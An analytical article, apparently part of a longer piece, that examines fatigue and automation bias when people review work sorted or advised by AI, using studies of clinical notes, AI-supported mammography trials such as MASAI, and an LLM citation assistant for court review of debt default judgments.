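| Decision | 8 a.m. | Noon | 1 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
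| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from some duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Referral to an emergency department | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Antibiotics, for respiratory infections | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Spinal X-ray, for lower back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Gutman and colleagues attribute the first three patterns to decision fatigue. They did not know how ill the soldiers were at different hours, and a soldier who wakes up with a fever probably goes to the clinic first thing. That alone would make sick leave most common in the morning. The last two rows each cover a single complaint, so the mix of patients should vary less over the day, and those rows show no consistent trend.

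Which direction of change counts as fatigue is also open to interpretation. The paper predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, because giving patients what they want ends the visit quickly. Sick notes do that too, yet the paper counts a fall in sick notes as a sign of fatigue. The sample of two million visits makes the percentages very precise but doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

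### Tiredness in the doctor's own words

All these studies measure tiredness indirectly, by hours worked, cases heard or the time of day. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, tried to detect it in doctors' notes. They had the notes that 60 doctors wrote on 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department between 2010 and 2012.

The researchers trained a simple statistical model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked on at least five of the past seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. The two groups saw very similar patients. Only 10 of 154 types of complaint differed significantly in frequency, about as many as would be expected by chance. The model used each note's length, its readability, its share of certain kinds of words and how predictable its wording was. To measure predictability, they had GPT-2, an early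 OpenAI language model, estimate how likely each word was given the words before it.

Overworked doctors wrote more predictable notes. They used fewer words such as "think" and "believe", wrote "I" less often and used more words of certainty, such as "clear" and "never". All the differences were small. Given one note from each group, the model identified the overworked doctor's note about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

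Hsu and colleagues argue that this modest score is not a failure. A doctor on her first shift of the week may have slept badly and write like an overworked one, so a prediction that gets her workload wrong could still correctly detect her tiredness, though they admit it could also simply be wrong. They therefore compared the model's predictions with other signs of fatigue that it had never seen. Predicted workload was higher on overnight shifts, after a week of irregular starting times, and later in a shift, when the doctor had already seen more patients.

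They then compared the score with the quality of doctors' decisions to test patients for a heart attack. They measured quality by the yield, the share of tests that found a problem, which is the precision of the decision to test. The journal version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), reports that the yield was 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. The number of days worked had no detectable relation to the yield.

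The preprint's evidence is interesting but weak, because the analysis covered only 1,017 patients and the result barely passed the usual test of significance. A lower yield could also come from a loss of skill or a looser criterion for testing. These explanations can't be separated because the analysis did not count heart attacks among the patients whom doctors chose not to test.

The score may also reflect the patient as much as the doctor. Notes about Black patients scored higher than notes about white patients, and the gap was more than twice the difference between overnight and other shifts. For Hispanic patients, the gap was nearly four times that difference. Yet the doctors who saw Black and Hispanic patients had not worked more days beforehand. The researchers suspect that the quality of attention was unequal, which their broad use of "fatigue" includes. But because the score varies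 more with the patient's ethnicity than with the night shift, it is a doubtful measure of tiredness alone.

The final experiment concerned notes written by software. The researchers gave a language model the first sentence of a real note, asked it to complete the patient's history and scored the result alongside the doctor's own version. The generated histories scored 74% higher for fatigue. (The preprint's abstract gives 17%, but its main text and the journal version both give 74%.)

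Developers train language models to predict the next word, so their text tends to be predictable, and predictability is the feature most strongly linked to overwork in the score. A high score therefore does not mean that the software has lapses like those of a tired doctor. The test also gave the model only one sentence about the patient, so it had to invent the rest, and an invented history is bound to be generic. A tool that works from a recording of the consultation or from the full file has real details to report.

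The researchers did not test whether doctors make worse decisions when they read generated notes. Their concern is still reasonable, because the unusual details of a case are hard to predict and may be the ones that matter. Tan also told the University of Chicago, in *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?*, that "writing is thinking". He accepts that AI may reduce doctors' fatigue, but a doctor who no longer writes the note may skip some of the reasoning involved in writing it. The researchers also write in the preprint that they suspect, but did not test, that clinicians checking generated notes would be poor at noticing which ones read like a tired colleague's work.

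## Mammograms sorted by an AI risk score

Breast screening offers firmer evidence than doctors' notes on how people review files that software has already handled. Many thousands of women go through the same procedure, and a cancer the reader misses often causes symptoms before the next appointment, so researchers can count many of these misses later.

The largest randomised test of this kind is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. It was also the first randomised trial of AI-supported screening to finish, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

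### One reader or two

Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which included women who attended four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After a radiographer had taken the images, the trial randomly assigned half the women to AI-supported reading and the rest to the usual double reading.

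In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Transpara was calibrated to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7.2% got a 10.

Radiologists could see the score before they opened the scan. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, each with its own score, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on after her own reading. The program flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as "extra high risk", and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. As usual, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

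Sixteen radiologists read the scans. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. They always knew which group it was, so they could have read one group's scans more carefully than the other's.

### More cancers from fewer readings

The table combines the 2025 results with the final results, reported after two more years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

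| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost no extra false positives. Their reading time probably fell by less than 44%, because the readings they skipped were second readings of the less suspicious scans, which tend to be quick.

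Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome. The team wanted to show that the AI group's rate was at most 20% higher than the control group's. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers.

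The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have caused no symptoms before the next screening, and the control group's sensitivity doesn't count similar cancers that its screening missed. Finding these cancers early could save lives, or it could mean treating some women for a disease that would never have harmed them. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and none of those confined to the milk ducts was of the lowest grade.

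The gain seems to have grown as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which implies rates of about 7.2 and 4.6 among the last 26,000. The numbers are small, so chance could explain the change, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers learned to use the software and perhaps came to trust it more. More trust would help when the software scores a mammogram correctly but do harm when it doesn't.

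MASAI changed the number of readers and introduced a risk score, marks on the images and an instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, all at once, so it cannot show which change produced the gain. It does show that readers did not simply follow the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the extra-high group, overruling the software about 400 times even though the trial's default was to recall. It is harder to check what readers did when the software wrongly suggested that a scan was fine.

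### "Normal" tags and a safety net in Germany

A much larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), sorted the scans differently. It covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. Software from the company Vara tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a safety-net alert showed her the suspicious spot and prompted her to reconsider.

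The radiologist therefore reached her own verdict before she saw any alert, which tends to limit automation bias. The safety net showed alerts on 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that readers would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some of them.

After statistical adjustment, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls fell slightly. The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some read all the "normal" scans in it, then switched to other software for the difficult ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. The team dropped its planned analysis and used a weighting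 method that had given the right answer in simulations. This is a reasonable fix, but it more than doubles the unadjusted gain, and the research team included Vara staff.

The software scored every scan, including those that radiologists read without the AI viewer, so "normal" scans read with the tag in view can be compared with those read without the viewer. MASAI's published results do not allow this comparison. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

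| Scans the software rated normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

If readers with the AI viewer had found cancers at the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. The missing 16 may be omission errors, but chance could just about explain the gap, the scans were not randomly assigned, and some radiologists in the comparison group had probably seen the tags in their lists. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may put automation bias to good use by discouraging needless recalls. But in these unadjusted counts, readers with the tag recalled "normal" women at least as often as readers without it, and the women they recalled were half as likely to have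 cancer.

Radiologists also read scans labeled "normal" faster, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans without a label and 99 for scans with an alert. Part of that difference is because some scans were easier to read than others.

Results from other designs vary. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Swedish trial in which software replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by 4%, and a Korean study in which software assisted a single reader and detection rose by 13.8%. The review's pooled estimate for these two and MASAI is a 13% rise, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise, but the review advises against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

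### The arithmetic of two piles

If a sorter sets aside some of the defective files, the people who read the rest must catch a larger share of the remaining defects to find as many as before, as the insurance clerk had to. Suppose an office has 10,000 files, 100 of them defective, and that reviewers who read everything catch 80 of the defects. A sorter then puts 8,000 files, 10 of them defective, in a low-risk pile that no one reads.

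If nobody reads the low-risk pile, reviewers must find 89% of the defects they see, the same target as the clerk's. If a light check of that pile finds five of its 10 defects, reviewers need to find only 75 of the other 90, or 83%.

How hard it is to reach 89% depends on which defects the sorter misplaced. If reviewers would have missed all 10 anyway, they already catch 80 of the other 90 and don't need to improve. If they would have caught eight of the 10, they catch 72 of the other 90 and must find eight more. An office can find out how many they would have caught only by having people read a sample of the low-risk pile without knowing that it is low-risk.

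In the German data, this loss would have been 2%. Radiologists who did not use the AI viewer found 25 of their 1,202 cancers among scans that the software rated normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans rated normal, detection would still have been 16.7% above the comparison group and recalls 15% below it. The calculation leaves out cancers in those scans that neither people nor software noticed, and it will be incomplete until interval cancers are counted.

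### Readers who know the odds

Sorting also changes how common defects are among the files a reviewer sees. In the example, defects appear in 1% of the unsorted files, 4.5% of the high-risk pile and about 0.1% of the low-risk pile. People usually need more evidence to flag something when targets are rare, so reviewers will probably flag more readily in the high-risk pile, and less readily in the low-risk pile, than they would in unsorted files.

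This may be enough to close the gap for the high-risk pile. If the clerk relaxes her criterion from its morning value of 0.22 to −0.16 and keeps her morning d′, she catches 89% of defects instead of 80% and wrongly flags 18% of sound files instead of 10%. That is about 350 false alarms on the pile's 1,910 sound files, compared with 990 when she read all 10,000 files. A real reviewer would do somewhat worse, because the sound files in that pile are the ones the software scored as high-risk, and many will look suspicious to her too.

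MASAI used this effect on purpose. Hernström and colleagues write that they showed readers the scores to create a "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms among low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers among high-risk ones. They cite Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists missed 30% of the cancers planted in their daily work, where about 1% of scans showed cancer, and 12% of the same cancers in a sitting where half did. The false alarm rate was 20% in daily work and 27% in the sitting, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the usual formulas, the criterion fell from 0.16 to −0.28 and d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.79, so something besides a change of criterion may have helped, such as the radiologists knowing they were being tested.

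Cancer was probably far more common in MASAI's high-risk pile than in the rest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same held in MASAI, about one high-risk scan in 13 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest. A radiologist who reads the lower-risk scans alone, knowing their scores, has good reason to expect no cancer. A long run of such scans might also add to the growing strictness that English readers showed over a session, though MASAI's reported results don't cover this.

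Evans and colleagues mention laboratory work in which a burst of images where targets were common changed how people searched later images where targets were rare. Reading the high-risk pile first might therefore help readers stay accurate on the low-risk pile. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

Calculations that reuse readers' old decisions can't show how those readers would have behaved if they had known which risk group they were reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, on the GEMINI study, includes a calculation of this kind, for a triage scheme that would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer.

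### Deliberately wrong ratings

Laboratory experiments can show how readers respond to a wrong score, because the researchers choose the score. In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

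| Experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers lost almost half their accuracy. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow the system when it rated a scan as more suspicious than it was.

These figures overstate what the software caused, because every rating came with a suggestion and the experiment had no unaided baseline. The 12 mammograms with wrong ratings may have been harder to read. A 30% error rate is also unusually high, though arguably that should have made the errors easier for readers to catch.

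*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplies the baseline. Ten specialist readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is the clearest evidence of omission errors in mammography.

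On the 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. This would be surprising if readers simply followed the software. One possible reason is that it displayed every mark with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so readers may have seen a low score and decided against a recall they would otherwise have made. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, which probably also made readers unusually ready to recall women to begin with.

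Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and found slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the software had missed. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI were more accurate overall, and they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient when the software marks the right areas, but it is likely to make readers miss a cancer that lies elsewhere.

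Experience may protect better against false alarms than against omissions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment on scans of the brain's arteries. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. An expert can examine a mark and reject it as a harmless variation, but has no mark to examine when the software misses an aneurysm.

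Confidence is a poor guide to which of these is happening. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their answers after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they became surer without finding anything new in the image.

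### How a net gain can hide deference

These experiments do not contradict MASAI, because a trial measures the software's net effect. Suppose 1,000 women with cancer are screened, and the software marks 900 of the cancers and misses 100. Without the software, readers would find 675 of the 900 and 71 of the 100, or 746 in total. With it, they find 729 of the 900, but their detection rate on the unmarked cancers drops as it did for Taib's readers, and they find 39 of the 100, for a total of 768. The trial would report 22 more cancers, but nobody could identify the 32 women whose cancers readers would have found without the software.

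If the software misses a share m of cancers, readers gain g on those it marks and lose l on those it misses, the net effect is

(1 − m) × g − m × l

If readers lose 32 percentage points on the cancers the software misses, and it misses 10% of cancers, they break even by gaining 3.6 points on the cancers it marks. In Taib's test set the software missed 14 of 40 cancers, and at that rate readers would need to gain 17 points. Test sets with many of the software's mistakes are the right way to measure the loss, l, but they provide little evidence on whether a screening programme should use the software. MASAI answers that question for one region, one product and one type of mammography machine, but leaves l unknown.

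The balance can also differ between kinds of cancer. Readers in MASAI's AI group found more of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see. The difference was not statistically significant, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier retrospective study does not support the idea that software gives lobular cancers low scores. Still, the same pattern appeared in a Spanish study, also in small numbers.

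Newer software may not reduce the loss much. The comparison of Transpara versions found that an update raised the share of cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5% among those readers had already found at screening, but the share among interval cancers stayed practically the same, at 44.5%.

Researchers could still use MASAI to measure deference directly. The trial did not run the software on the control group's scans, but researchers could run it on the stored images now. They could then compare women with low scores in the two groups by how many of their cancers the radiologists found at screening and how many appeared later. If the AI group's single readers missed more, researchers would need a second comparison to separate the effect of seeing the score from the effect of losing the second reader.

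## Court review of debt judgments with AI-flagged defects

The MASAI trial did not establish how often radiologists made mistakes because they followed the software. A study of court files comes closer to showing how often reviewers do this, because a careful reader can usually tell from the file whether a debt claim meets each legal requirement.

When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor without a trial. This is called a default judgment, and it can lead to deductions from the debtor's wages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. When they don't respond, only the court's own reviewer checks the creditor's paperwork for mistakes.

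### Four minutes a file

Many of these creditors are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders and try to collect them. California law requires more proof from them than from other creditors. According to Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California*, a debt buyer must make specific allegations, attach documents showing the debt, and support everything with business records and a sworn declaration before it can win by default. After the law took effect, the default judgment rate fell for third-party creditors compared with original lenders.

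The rules only work if somebody checks the paperwork. In Los Angeles, research attorneys (staff lawyers who prepare cases for the judges) handle as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. A file averages about 55 pages, and the attorneys check it against more than a dozen requirements in roughly four minutes, an estimate based on the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours available. Law students who applied the same rules for the study, without a queue, took 14.1 minutes a case. At the students' pace, 30,000 files would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000.

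The queue is also growing. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data.

### What the court had missed

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 that had ended in default judgments. They grouped the legal rules into seven requirements. For example, the debt buyer must prove the date of the last payment and sue within four years of it, and must prove every sale of the debt since the original lender wrote it off (the "chain of title").

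In 4% of the cases, the defects were serious enough that the court should have refused judgment. In 10%, the creditor asked for more than its original complaint allowed, and the court should have reduced the award. In 32%, the creditor should have had to correct its complaint first.

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier version of the study, covered 100 granted judgments and found 37 that needed amendment, four that needed a reduction and four that the court should have refused. These percentages are rough, since the share needing a reduction more than doubled in the larger sample. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments a year. Four percent of 30,000 judgments is 1,200, but with a sample of 188, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, or 600 to 2,400 judgments.

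An audit of granted judgments can find only the defects that the court missed. To learn how many the court caught, the researchers drew about half their sample from requests for judgment, before knowing the outcomes. (The paper gives the size of this half as both 96 and 92.) The court had granted all of these requests, including six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

The answer key was also a human judgment, the majority view of three law students who assessed each case independently. On the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, pairs of students agreed 92% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When nearly every file is sound, two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time whether or not they can spot a defect.

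### Quotes first, then a verdict

The team built a tool called the Default Assistant to help with the check. It works through each requirement in the same steps:

1. Text recognition software converts the scanned filings into text and preserves the layout of tables.
2. The tool splits the text by page and indexes each page by its meaning, so that it can search for a topic without needing the exact words.
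3. For each part of a requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that best match a query the researchers wrote.
4. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables in those pages that bear on the requirement.
5. Ordinary code looks for each quote in the original file, allowing for small differences such as spacing. It substitutes the file's exact wording and discards any quote it can't find.
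6. The model receives the surviving quotes and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

A reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page. If any part of a requirement fails, the whole requirement fails.

The tool cites its evidence because explanations tend to reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Finding the last payment date in 55 pages is slow, but checking a highlighted sentence that gives the date takes seconds.

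Step 5 prevents invented quotes, a common failing of language models, but a genuine quote can still support a wrong verdict. Suppose the assistant marks the requirement as satisfied and cites a sentence in the complaint that gives a last payment in December 2022. If a bank statement on a page it failed to retrieve shows that the last payment was in 2018, the citation is accurate but the claim is too old. The reviewer would have to look beyond the citation to find this out, because the software can't cite a page it overlooked. Worledge and colleagues report that such retrieval failures were rare on the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

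They also swapped the defendants' names for ones that suggest a different race or gender and ran the assistant again on 155 cases. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups.

### Sixty-six law students

To test whether the assistant helps people, the team recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. The students took an 80-minute training course, designed with one of the court's research attorneys, that included practice cases. Then, in separate rooms, they each reviewed 12 cases, marking every requirement as satisfied or not and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. They had 10 minutes per case, and the website marked anything unfinished by then as satisfied.

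The results rest on 204 case reviews in each group, but 66 students with 12 cases each would be expected to produce 792 reviews, or 396 per group. Worledge and colleagues call the aided group "citation-assisted" in one place, so there may have been other groups whose results they don't report.

Aided students judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided ones, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Both differences were highly statistically significant, but the paper doesn't mention adjusting for each student having reviewed many cases, an adjustment that would normally make the results less certain. The earlier version, with 217 reviews per group, reported a 4.9-point (5.6%) gain in accuracy and the same 25.9% time saving.

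In an article on debt lawsuits, the Pew Charitable Trusts writes that AI-supported review can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those were the largest statistically significant gains on single requirements in the earlier version of the study, each for a different requirement. Across all seven requirements, the results imply about 39% fewer errors in the earlier version and about 45% fewer in the current one.

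The time saving may not carry over to the court. The published figures imply that students without the tool spent about 5.8 minutes on a case and students with it about 4.3. The court's research attorneys already take about four minutes, so even the students with the tool were no faster. Experienced staff would probably be faster with the tool than the students were, but the court may gain more in accuracy than in time.

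### The score of a reviewer who reads nothing

The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than it looks, because most files meet most requirements. The published accuracy, precision and recall are detailed enough to recover the number of errors of each kind:

| Requirement | Defective files (of 204) | Defects missed, unaided | Defects missed, aided | Sound files rejected, unaided | Sound files rejected, aided | Accuracy, aided | Accuracy if every file is accepted |
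|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 | 88% | 84% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 | 92% | 91% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 | 91% | 91% |
| Balance at write-off | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 | 95% | 93% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 | 93% | 97% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 99% | 100% |
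| All seven | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 | 94% | 94% |

On chain of title, a reviewer who accepted every file unread would be right 97% of the time, compared with 93% for aided students, but would accept all six defective files. (The earlier version gave 96% and 92%.) Across all seven requirements, accepting everything produces 89 errors, while aided students made 91 and unaided students made 167. Accepting everything therefore produces the fewest errors, and it is roughly what the court was already doing when it granted every request in the audit sample.

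Accuracy can't show whether the assistant would fix the problem that the audit found. Of the 76 errors it prevented, 68 were wrong rejections of sound files, each of which sends a valid claim back and creates more work for the court. But the audit was concerned about defendants who lose when they shouldn't, and the important number for them is missed defects. These fell from 22 to 14, which raised sensitivity from 75% to 84%. Six of the eight extra catches were on one requirement, that the request must match the complaint, and aided students also rejected more sound files on that requirement.

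Signal detection measures give a fairer overall picture. With all seven requirements pooled, d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.6 while the criterion stayed at 0.28, so the aided students had become better at telling good files from bad ones rather than simply more lenient. This is good evidence for the tool, though the values are approximate because they combine seven different judgements.

The evidence is weakest on the most serious defects. Eleven of the 204 reviews involved a file that the court should have refused outright. Unaided students rejected eight of them and aided students rejected nine. Both groups caught three of six chain-of-title defects, which require the reviewer to trace a series of sales and judge whether the evidence links them.

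Accepting a file is usually correct, so the rule for unfinished items would have raised accuracy and lowered sensitivity for students who ran out of time. Unaided students were slower and probably ran out of time more often. If so, the true difference in accuracy is larger than the published one, and the difference in missed defects is smaller. The effect is probably modest, since the average unaided review took well under 10 minutes.

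### Did the students defer to the assistant?

Lawyers and judges are often told to check AI output carefully. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that nobody can calibrate these checks without knowing how often the tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are and how easily they can be detected, and that research barely describes any of the three. The published figures imply that the Default Assistant made 106 wrong recommendations out of 1,428, or 7%.

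The aided students made 91 errors and the assistant alone made 106, so the students did not simply copy it. They did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements. On the seventh, whether the request matched the complaint, the aided students made 19 errors and the assistant alone made 14.

Reviewers can outperform the AI assistant and still show automation bias, because good advice on most items can hide the errors that bad advice causes, as it can in breast screening.

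The earlier version of the study had no analysis that could detect over-reliance on the assistant. The only hint of it was that aided students caught two fewer defects than unaided students on one requirement and one fewer on another, differences too small to mean much. For the current version, Worledge and colleagues compared the two groups on the items where the assistant was wrong. Aided students caught most of its mistakes, but they generally got slightly fewer of these items right than unaided students did. The difference was only a few cases per requirement, but it appeared across requirements, and the researchers conclude that over-reliance is hard to eliminate.

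Automation bias was present but small, and the benefit of the good advice outweighed it. The bias looks much smaller than in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, where readers' sensitivity on cancers that the software had missed fell by almost half. The citations may be part of the reason, but the experiment can't confirm that, because the paper reports no group that saw recommendations without them. The tasks also differ, since a date in a court file is easier to verify than a faint shadow on an X-ray.

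The published comparison also combines errors of omission, which may cause a defendant to lose wrongly, with errors of commission, which force the creditor to file again. A court worried about unjust judgments needs the omission rate, and measuring it would take many more defective files than this study had. The time limit also complicates the comparison, because when the assistant wrongly flagged a sound file and the student ran out of time, the website's automatic "satisfied" would have counted as the student correcting the software.

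Students also made the opposite error of overruling correct advice. If they caught more than half of the assistant's 106 mistakes, they followed at most 52, so at least 39 of their own 91 errors were of this kind. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore cause as many errors as it prevented.

With the assistant, students' average confidence rose by 2.2 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (the earlier version found 2.6, also not significant). Unaided students rated their confidence at about 73 and were right 88% of the time, so they were underconfident if the scale works like a probability. Accuracy rose more than confidence did with the assistant, which is the opposite of the usual worry. Students may still have been overconfident on the items where the assistant was wrong, but the paper doesn't report confidence separately for those.

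### Highlights and summaries in an earlier experiment

Worledge and colleagues think theirs may be the first study of people working with AI on a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier randomised experiment, found a gain only in speed. In that experiment, 206 law students read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some AI highlighting of the text, some both and some neither.

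Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, 29.7% less than students without AI, who took over 22 minutes. Summaries alone saved no time, and students with both summaries and highlighting were slower than those with highlighting alone. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. Nielsen and colleagues call the groups' accuracy statistically equivalent, but their test could rule out only differences of more than about seven percentage points, and the whole gain in the court study was smaller than that.

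The summaries probably failed because one sentence about a dispute can't answer detailed questions about it. Highlighting keeps the full document in front of the reader and helps her navigate it, and the Default Assistant's citations do roughly the same. However, Nielsen and colleagues deliberately used only the 58 of 100 available complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had both rated fit to publish. The experiment therefore didn't test how students respond to bad advice, so its finding that quality held up doesn't cover that case.

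Neither experiment guarantees a benefit in other offices, and a trial of AI help with unemployment claims found no gain. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on software that advises judges on pretrial release and sentencing, and concludes that it has had at most modest effects. Those tools predict what a defendant will do, which a judge can't look up, whereas a debt file already contains the evidence.

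### From one session to a courthouse

A single session can't show what reviewers do after months with the same tool. They might learn where it fails, stop opening the citations because the last hundred were fine, or ignore the tool altogether. Nielsen and colleagues cite research in which the influence of risk assessments on judges faded with time, probably as the judges went back to their old habits. The study also provides little evidence about tiredness. Each student reviewed cases for at most two hours, and Worledge and colleagues do not report whether performance changed between the first case and the twelfth.

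If the assistant were wrong on 1% of requirements instead of 7%, it would cause less damage overall, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of its mistakes because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

In her column *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, supports tools of this kind because much of default review consists of structured questions and a reviewer can follow links back to the record. But she warns that a court-wide tool would repeat a mistake far more consistently than any single judge. Large debt buyers file thousands of cases, presumably with similar paperwork, so a tool that misread one company's standard declaration could be wrong in all of them. Courts could notice such errors by having people who had not seen the tool's recommendations check a random sample of accepted files.

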